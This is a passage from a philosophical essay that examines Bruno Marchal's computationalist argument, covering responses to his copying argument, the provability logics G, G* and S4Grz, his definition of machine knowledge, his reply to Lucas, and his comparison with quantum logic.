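Even if numbers exist timelessly and independently of us, as platonism holds, that might not be enough to produce experience. Jones argues that platonism gives us programs, whereas a computationalist believes that experience comes from a process. Few people would say yes to a doctor who proposed to record their brain on a tape and leave the tape in a filing cabinet. A full description of one run of the program would not help, because it would be a recording, with no counterfactuals. Including every possible run would restore the counterfactuals, but it would also bring in all the white rabbits, which are experiences that break the regularities of physics.

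A defender of Marchal can reply that time may not be fundamental even in physics. Many physicists think of the universe as a four-dimensional block in which nothing moves and earlier and later are just positions. If we can have experiences in such a block, experience might require only that the steps of a computation have an order. Meeker also suggested in the 2015 discussion that order is enough. This is a good answer to the complaint that nothing happens in arithmetic, but it doesn't remove the difference between a block universe that exists and a true description of one that might have existed.

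Marchal and his supporters ultimately rely on Ockham's razor. They argue that if arithmetic can explain why people observe a physical world, we don't need to assume that a separate physical world exists. Marchal told Rudnyi and the others that insisting on matter is like a creationist accepting the evidence for evolution but adding that God was needed to make it possible. David Nyman, another participant, argued that anyone who demands to see the computer begs the question, because saying that something exists in a fundamental theory means saying that it explains things.

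By Nyman's own standard, the assumption of a physical world holds up well. Physicists who make it can calculate how long the pen will take to reach the floor. Nobody has calculated this from a measure on computations, or used one to show that the pen is likely to fall at all. When biologists dropped God from their account of evolution, they had natural selection as a replacement. Ockham's razor would favour arithmetic if arithmetic explained as much as physics does with fewer assumptions, but it does not yet do so because the measure problem is unsolved.

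### Three ways to respond

In the 2015 discussion, Stathis Papaioannou said that, as Marchal sees it, either computationalism is false or experience does not depend on physical activity.

Someone who gives up computationalism has to say no to the doctor, however finely he copies the brain. Jones thinks this may be right, because a simulated aeroplane does not fly, and consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of in the way that flight depends on air. But a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, and nobody knows whether consciousness is more like flight or chess. Terren Suydam pointed out to the list that one could in principle build a computer from switches and ping-pong balls and run a simulated brain on it. Papaioannou found a conscious ping-pong machine no more absurd than a mind made of brain cells, which are little bags of water.

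Without fundamental matter, brains and pens would still be as real as anything in physics, but physics would describe regularities in what people experience across many computations. Marchal chooses this option, and to justify it he needs the measure.

A computationalist can also keep matter by rejecting a step of the argument. This currently looks like the most defensible response, because a computationalist can argue that no dovetailer has run for long enough to make a difference, that experience depends on a machine's dispositions as well as its activity, and that a true statement about a computation is not a running computation. The first claim depends on cosmology. If astronomers found good evidence that the universe could support computers forever, and that one of them would run every program, a computationalist would have to answer step 7 itself, probably by challenging the assumption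 that infinitely many copies of a person have definite weights.

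## Marchal's account of the first person in provability logic

Even if step 8 succeeded, it would show only that physics must follow from arithmetic, not how to derive it. Marchal attempts the derivation in the second half of his 2004 paper, where he makes most use of Gödel's theorems. He still assumes mechanism about experience, but the machines he now considers are programs that prove statements of arithmetic. He "interviews" such a machine by working out what it could correctly prove about itself.

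### Two logics of provability

Marchal writes Bp for "the machine proves p", the same arithmetical statement as □p. He reads B as "believes" because he counts a machine as believing whatever it proves. His machine contains Peano arithmetic and is sound.

Provability logic describes how B behaves when letters such as p and q stand for any sentences of arithmetic. Marchal uses two systems. The first, G, which most logicians call GL after Gödel and Löb, has the laws of ordinary propositional logic and two axioms about B.

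- B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq)
- B(Bp → p) → Bp

It also has two rules. The first lets one infer C from A and A → C, and the second, called necessitation, lets one infer BA from A. The second axiom is Löb's theorem, in a form that the machine itself can prove.

The formula Bp → BBp can be derived, so it doesn't need to be an axiom. Let q be the sentence "p and Bp". If p is true, then Bq → q is true, because Bq implies Bp. Necessitation and the first axiom turn this into Bp → B(Bq → q), and Löb's axiom then gives Bp → Bq. Since q includes Bp, Bq implies BBp, and therefore Bp → BBp.

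G* contains every theorem of G plus the axiom Bp → p, which means that whatever the machine proves is true. It lacks the rule of necessitation. If it had the rule, one could infer B(B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1) from B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Löb's axiom would then give B(0 = 1), and Bp → p would give 0 = 1.

| Formula | In words | Theorem of G? | Theorem of G*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bp → BBp | if the machine proves p, it proves that it does | yes | yes |
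| ¬B(0 = 1) → ¬B¬B(0 = 1) | if the machine is consistent, it does not prove that it is | yes | yes |
| ¬B(0 = 1) | the machine is consistent | no | yes |
| ¬B¬B(0 = 1) | the machine does not prove that it is consistent | no | yes |
| Bp → p | if the machine proves p, then p is true | no | yes |

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that these few axioms are enough to derive everything that the machine can prove about its own provability in this simple language. His first theorem is that G proves a formula exactly when the machine proves every arithmetical sentence that the formula can stand for. His second theorem is that G* proves a formula exactly when all those sentences are true. G* therefore captures everything that is true about the machine's provability in this language, and Marchal calls it the machine's "guardian angel".

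The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sketches the proof of the first theorem. The proof uses finite trees of points, in which Bp is true at a point if p is true at every later point on the branches from it. G proves exactly the formulas that are true at the root of every such tree, so any formula G does not prove is false at the root of some tree. Solovay found sentences of arithmetic that simulate that tree closely enough to make the formula's translation into arithmetic unprovable.

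The trees also show why G does not prove Bp → p. At the end of a branch there are no further points, so Bp is true there for every p, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A program can decide whether G proves a given formula, because there are only finitely many trees of the relevant size. A program can also decide this for G*, because G* proves a formula exactly when G can derive it from the assumptions Bq → q, one for each Bq in the formula.

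Saitou and Noguchi checked both of Solovay's theorems in Lean and stated exactly what they require. The first needs only 1-consistency, but the second needs soundness. They also checked a more general version that covers some machines Marchal leaves out. For example, if we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the resulting machine proves its own inconsistency, and its logic is G with the extra axiom B(0 = 1).

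### The knower

B does not behave like knowledge. Whatever someone knows is true, and an idealised knower could know this about itself, but by Löb's theorem the machine proves Bp → p only when it already proves p. To define knowledge, Marchal goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Theaetetus suggests to Socrates that knowledge is correct judgement. The machine knows p, written Cp, if it proves p and p is true:

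Cp means Bp & p.

Marchal uses B for the machine's third-person description of itself, in terms of code numbers and proofs, and C for its first-person point of view. Cp adds to Bp the condition that p is true. For a sound machine the two are equivalent, since everything it proves is true. G* proves this equivalence, but G does not, because the equivalence implies Bp → p, which G cannot prove in general. The machine therefore knows exactly what it proves but cannot prove in general that this is so.

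In his memoir, Marchal credits George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and A. V. Kuznetsov and A. Y. Muravitsky with independently finding the complete logic of C in the late 1970s. This logic, called S4Grz, has four axioms and the same two rules as G.

- C(p → q) → (Cp → Cq)
- Cp → p
- Cp → CCp
- C(C(p → Cp) → p) → p

The first three are close to Reinhardt's principles for an idealised knower and are easy to check. For instance, Cp → p means that if Bp and p are both true, then p is true. This is a law of ordinary logic, so the machine proves it, and the knower knows that whatever it knows is true.

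The fourth axiom comes from the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk and is harder to put into words. In diagrams of states of knowledge, it rules out leaving a state for a different one and later returning. Marchal takes this as a logic of subjective time, in which knowledge develops irreversibly. But the axioms do not mention time, and the order of the states in such a diagram need not be chronological.

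C can behave differently from B. Let p be the statement that the machine is consistent. Then Cp means that the machine is consistent and proves that it is. By the second incompleteness theorem, which the machine can prove about itself, these cannot both be true. So the machine proves that it does not know that it is consistent, although it cannot prove that it does not prove its own consistency.

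Let p be the statement that the machine is inconsistent. The machine does not know p, because p is false. It also does not know that it does not know p, since that would require a proof of its own consistency. This example connects the knower with intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement requires a proof and "p or not p" is not a general law. In a translation Gödel suggested in 1933, "p or not p" becomes "I know p, or I know that I do not know p", which fails here. According to *The Monadic Grzegorczyk Logic* (2024), both intuitionistic propositional logic and Grzegorczyk's logic can be translated exactly into G.

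G and G* prove the same formulas if every B is replaced by C, as Saitou and Noguchi also confirmed in Lean. The gap between what is true and what the machine can prove therefore disappears for statements only about the knower.

### Is correct belief knowledge?

Socrates rejects Theaetetus's suggestion because a skilful lawyer may persuade a jury of a fact that only an eyewitness to a robbery could know. The jurors then judge correctly but do not know what happened.

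Having a proof does not protect a machine from this objection, because a proof is only as good as its axioms. Suppose a programmer adds Goldbach's conjecture to the axioms of Peano arithmetic on a whim. If the conjecture is true, the new machine is sound and proves it in one line, so by Marchal's definition the machine knows it. Most people would say that neither the machine nor the programmer knew that the conjecture was true.

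Marchal replies that philosophers who reject the definition are in effect claiming that they can tell whether they are awake or dreaming. He thinks someone who is awake and believes they are awake may know it, even though a dreamer could believe the same thing just as firmly. This is reasonable for waking, but it does not follow that every correct belief is knowledge. One can deny that the jurors know who committed the robbery without claiming to be able to tell waking from dreaming.

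The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing formal provability with knowledge or combining them in one system, because Bp → p is a basic law of knowledge but not a law of G. Marchal's definition deals with this difficulty, since Cp → p is a law of S4Grz. But the definition still makes knowledge depend on what one fixed program can prove. Marchal says in the memoir that he is less sure of his definitions of knowledge and observation than of the copying argument, and that other choices are possible.

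### Why the machine cannot define its own knower

The machine can express Cp for any single sentence p by writing "Bp and p". A definition of the knower would have to be a single formula K(x), true of the code numbers of exactly the sentences that the machine knows. Suppose such a formula exists and the machine can show that it is correct, so that for every sentence p with code number n, the machine proves "K(n) if and only if Bp and p". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D, with code number d, for which the machine proves "D if and only if not K(d)".

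1. The machine proves "D if and only if not (BD and D)".
2. If D were false, then "BD and D" would be false too, so by line 1 D would be true. This is ordinary logic, so the machine proves D.
3. By condition D1, it also proves BD.
4. It therefore proves "BD and D", and by line 1 it proves "not D". So the machine is inconsistent.

Therefore, no consistent machine can prove of any formula that it defines what the machine knows. Marchal gives a more general version, close to the result of Myhill and Montague that posed a problem for Penrose. For any formula, a consistent machine cannot prove both that everything the formula applies to is true and that the formula applies to whatever the machine proves.

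Marchal concludes that the first person "is unnameable by itself" and cannot really believe it is any machine that somebody could describe from outside. He suggests this might explain why some people are reluctant to accept a digital body or afraid of being copied.

The word "unnameable" is too strong. Since the machine is sound, the sentences it knows are exactly its theorems. Anyone who has the program can define that set, and so can the machine, because its language contains the formula "x has a proof", which is true of exactly the sentences it knows. The machine cannot prove that this formula is correct, because it would have to prove its own soundness. But for each sentence p, it can prove that if Bp → p holds, then Bp and Cp are equivalent, much as it can prove that its Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent.

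The knower of a sound machine therefore differs from arithmetical truth, although Marchal treats the two as similar. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, regardless of what anyone can prove about the formula.

The knower of an unsound machine, by contrast, is undefinable in arithmetic, even for an outsider. Suppose the machine proves a false sentence S. For any sentence p, it then also proves "S or p", which is true exactly when p is true. If some formula picked out the machine's true theorems, one could use it to define truth for all of arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. But the knower is undefinable here because truth is, rather than because of anything about the machine's point of view, and G* does not apply to such a machine.

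Marchal's machine can also know different things about itself depending on whether "know" means B or C. It can prove which program determines B, but not that the program proves only truths. If "I know" means B, it is like Alexander's machine, which knows its own program but not its own truthfulness. If "I know" means C, it is like Reinhardt's knower, which knows that its knowledge is true but not which program matches it. The machine is the same in both cases, so it is misleading to conclude without qualification that a machine's first person cannot recognise itself as a machine.

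### Marchal's answer to Lucas

Some opponents of mechanism argue that because a machine cannot define knowledge in its own language, it cannot know anything, whereas people can. Marchal answers that people are in the same position. The proof applies to anyone, machine or not, whose knowledge satisfies the same principles and who tries to define it in a language to which the diagonal lemma applies.

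Marchal traces Lucas's mistake to a confusion between Bp and Bp & p, which amounts to taking one's own soundness for granted. In G, a machine can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. Lucas cannot say anything stronger about himself unless he assumes his own consistency, in which case he is using a theorem of G* as though it were a theorem of G. This restates the objection about consistency compactly and shows that a machine can carry out the correct part of Lucas's reasoning.

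Marchal's account does not show that Lucas is a machine, because G* describes any sound machine and Lucas could deny that he is one.

Marchal also agrees with Judson Webb that incompleteness supports mechanism. Church's thesis implies that no program can list exactly the programs that always halt, and therefore that no sound theory proves every truth about halting. Gödel had already proved incompleteness for a particular system without relying on the thesis. A complete theory of this sort would have refuted the thesis, so Gödel's result supports it, as a successful prediction supports a scientific theory. This is good evidence for Church's thesis, which concerns what people can calculate by rote, but much weaker evidence that a digital copy of a brain would have experiences.

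### Can a brain be a sound prover?

Marchal's logics describe a machine that accepts every logical consequence of what it accepts and makes no mistakes in arithmetic or about its own proofs. No brain is like this. Someone can accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic and reject one of its theorems, and most people have some beliefs that contradict others.

Marchal chooses sound machines because he wants a machine serious enough not to assert both that London is the capital of France and that it is not. He admits that there is no general method for finding the sound ones among complicated machines. He also allows a machine to learn by adopting a new axiom, which makes it a new machine to which G and G* also apply. That is correct only if the new axiom is true and the original machine was sound.

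Assuming that a reasoner is consistent is unlike a physicist's assumption that a plane is frictionless. A block on a slightly rough plane behaves almost as it would on a frictionless one, but a formal system with a single contradiction proves everything. A contradiction in a person's beliefs usually has no such effect, which suggests that those beliefs are not much like the theorems of a formal system, even an imperfect one. Computationalism requires a simulation of a brain to be accurate, but it doesn't require the simulated person to be right. The program might be entirely reliable and still represent someone who believed that 7 × 8 is 54.

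### From copying to consistency

Steps 1 to 5 of the copying argument do not use incompleteness. A simple robot that did no arithmetic would have the traveller's difficulty if somebody copied it. Conversely, a consistent machine that contains Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, even if nobody copies it.

In a note to the 2004 paper, Marchal says only that incompleteness can be "intuitively related" to 1-indeterminacy. The note is attached to Benacerraf's conclusion that if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which machine we are. Marchal adds that we are then even less able to know which computation supports us. But these are different kinds of ignorance. Alexander's machine has a correct description of its own program but lacks a proof that the program is truthful. A traveller in a closed box could have a complete description of her program and a proof that it is sound,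 and still not know whether she was in Washington or Moscow.

Marchal connects Gödel's theorems and first-person indeterminacy through the idea of a consistent extension from step 1. The traveller can add either "I am in Washington" or "I am in Moscow" to her beliefs without contradiction. In logic, a sentence p is consistent with what a machine proves exactly when the machine does not prove p's negation, and this condition is written ¬B¬p. A sentence that the machine proves is true in every consistent extension that settles every sentence.

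If both copies receive coffee, "I will get coffee" is true in all of the traveller's extensions, but "I will be in Washington" is true in only some of them. The analogy is useful, but logic allows far more extensions than the copying machine produces. For example, adding the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent extension, even though Peano arithmetic contains no proof of 0 = 1. Marchal therefore has to say which extensions matter for prediction.

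### Betting and quantum logic

At the ends of branches in Solovay's trees, Bp is true for every p because there are no further points. If Bp meant "p is certain to happen", every event and its opposite would be certain there. Marchal therefore adds the condition that p is consistent. He writes Pp for "Bp & ¬B¬p" and reads it as betting on p. If Pp is true, P¬p is false, as one would want if P meant "has probability 1". He also considers Op, which adds the condition that p is true.

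The second change restricts the letters to sentences of the form "there is a number with property p", where a program can check the property for any given number. The statement that the universal dovetailer reaches a certain state has this form. If such a sentence is true, the machine can find the number and prove the sentence, and it can prove in general that it can do this. So Marchal adds p → Bp as an axiom for single letters. The axiom would be false if p could be any sentence, since a consistent machine does not prove that it is consistent. Albert Visser proved that G with this axiom, and a corresponding version of G*, are complete for sentences of this kind.

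| Point of view | Definition | Logic for all sentences | Logic for the restricted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| knowing | Bp & p | S4Grz | S4Grz1 |
| betting | Bp & ¬B¬p | Z and Z* | Z1 and Z1* |
| betting correctly | Bp & ¬B¬p & p | X and X* | X1 and X1* |

A starred logic covers what is true of the machine, and an unstarred one covers what the machine can prove. Marchal expects Z1* to be the logic of physical predictions that have probability 1.

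Marchal compares it with quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann introduced in 1936. Quantum logic drops the rule of ordinary logic that "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". For example, an electron's spin is either up or down when measured along a vertical axis, and either left or right when measured along a horizontal one. If the spin is up, "up, and left or right" counts as true, because "left or right" is always true. But no quantum state has a definite value along both axes, so neither "up and left" nor "up and right" is true.

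In 1974 Goldblatt showed how to translate a basic version of quantum logic into a modal logic, a logic of necessity and possibility. The characteristic axiom of that modal logic is that if p is true, then p is necessarily possible. Marchal found the same formula in Z1*, where p is a sentence of the restricted kind, P is read as necessity, and ¬P¬ as possibility.

1. The machine proves p, and it also proves that it does, so both Bp and BBp are true.
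2. ¬P¬p is equivalent to "Bp or ¬B¬p". Since the machine proves Bp, it proves ¬P¬p.
3. The machine is consistent, so it does not prove the negation of ¬P¬p.
4. By lines 2 and 3, P¬P¬p is true.

Line 3 uses the machine's consistency, and Z1 does not prove the formula. Marchal playfully calls the formula the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation" and regards it as the start of a confirmation of computationalism.

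The proof of the formula is weak evidence that Z1* is a quantum logic. It uses only the machine's consistency and its ability to verify true sentences of a certain kind. The formula is also compatible with ordinary logic, since it would reduce to p → p if "necessarily p" just meant p. Quantum logic differs from ordinary logic by lacking some of its laws, so showing that Z1* is a quantum logic would require showing that those laws fail in it.

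Marchal also describes a technical mismatch, which he calls the bad news. Goldblatt's modal logic has the rule of necessitation, but Z1* lacks both that rule and the weaker rule that if p implies q, then the necessity of p implies the necessity of q. The logic of the restricted knower, S4Grz1, does have necessitation and also proves the formula. Marchal at first overlooked this logic because he thought the restriction would reduce it to ordinary propositional logic, until Éric Vandenbussche pointed out the mistake.

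### Has anyone derived the physics?

Marchal has not derived any known physical law from these logics. In 2004 he left open whether they satisfy the laws that physicists usually expect of a quantum logic, and whether they violate Bell's inequalities. These inequalities limit how strongly distant measurements can be correlated if each result depends only on local facts that were settled beforehand. Quantum mechanics and experimental results both violate them. Marchal conjectured that one could define a quantum computer in his logics or in richer versions of them. The 2023 English translation of his memoir lists much the same problems, but the French text it translates is older.

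The question about Bell's inequalities has an exact answer, because a program can decide which formulas Z1* proves. Once someone has expressed an inequality as a formula of the right kind, anybody could check it. If Z1* disagreed with experiments, that would count against Marchal's account as a whole, but not necessarily against computationalism. The fault might lie in his definition of betting, and his own doubts about the definitions make this more likely.

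Agreement would not amount to a derivation of quantum mechanics either, because a logic of statements with probability 1 does not by itself give the probabilities of other events. Marchal hopes that the logics will have the structure of subspaces of a Hilbert space, the mathematical setting of quantum mechanics. Known theorems might then supply the missing probabilities. Without that result, the measure problem from step 7 remains, and no one has yet calculated from arithmetic how an electron or a dropped pen will behave.

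### Sensations as unprovable truths

Some formulas are theorems of Z1* but not of Z1, so they are true of the machine but the machine cannot prove them. The same is true of X1* and X1. Marchal proposes that these formulas describe sensations, such as pleasure and pain. People are certain of their sensations but cannot prove to anyone else what they are like. On his account, one theory would include both physical laws, which a machine can communicate, and sensations, which it cannot. He thinks this is an advantage over ordinary physics, which leaves out the first person.

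For example, P(0 = 0) means that the machine proves 0 = 0 and does not prove its negation. The first half is easy to prove, and the second amounts to the machine's consistency. P(0 = 0) is therefore true but unprovable by the machine, so it belongs to Z1* and not to Z1. An outsider who uses set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so can establish P(0 = 0) for a machine that proves only the theorems of Peano arithmetic. In this respect P(0 = 0) does not resemble a toothache, since a dentist could not feel the patient's pain by adopting stronger axioms.

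The patient is sure of her pain and can easily report it, though she may not be able to convey what it is like. By contrast, the machine can express its own consistency but has no proof of it, and need not have any other way of knowing it.

Marchal assumes from the start that a suitable machine could have a person's experiences, so he does not have to prove that machines have sensations. He proposes where a logical description of the machine might leave room for them. However, the same unprovable formulas are true of any sound program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, even one that does nothing else. Either such a program has sensations, or something besides unprovability determines which truths are felt. Computationalism does not imply that the program has sensations, since the program is not a copy of anyone's brain.
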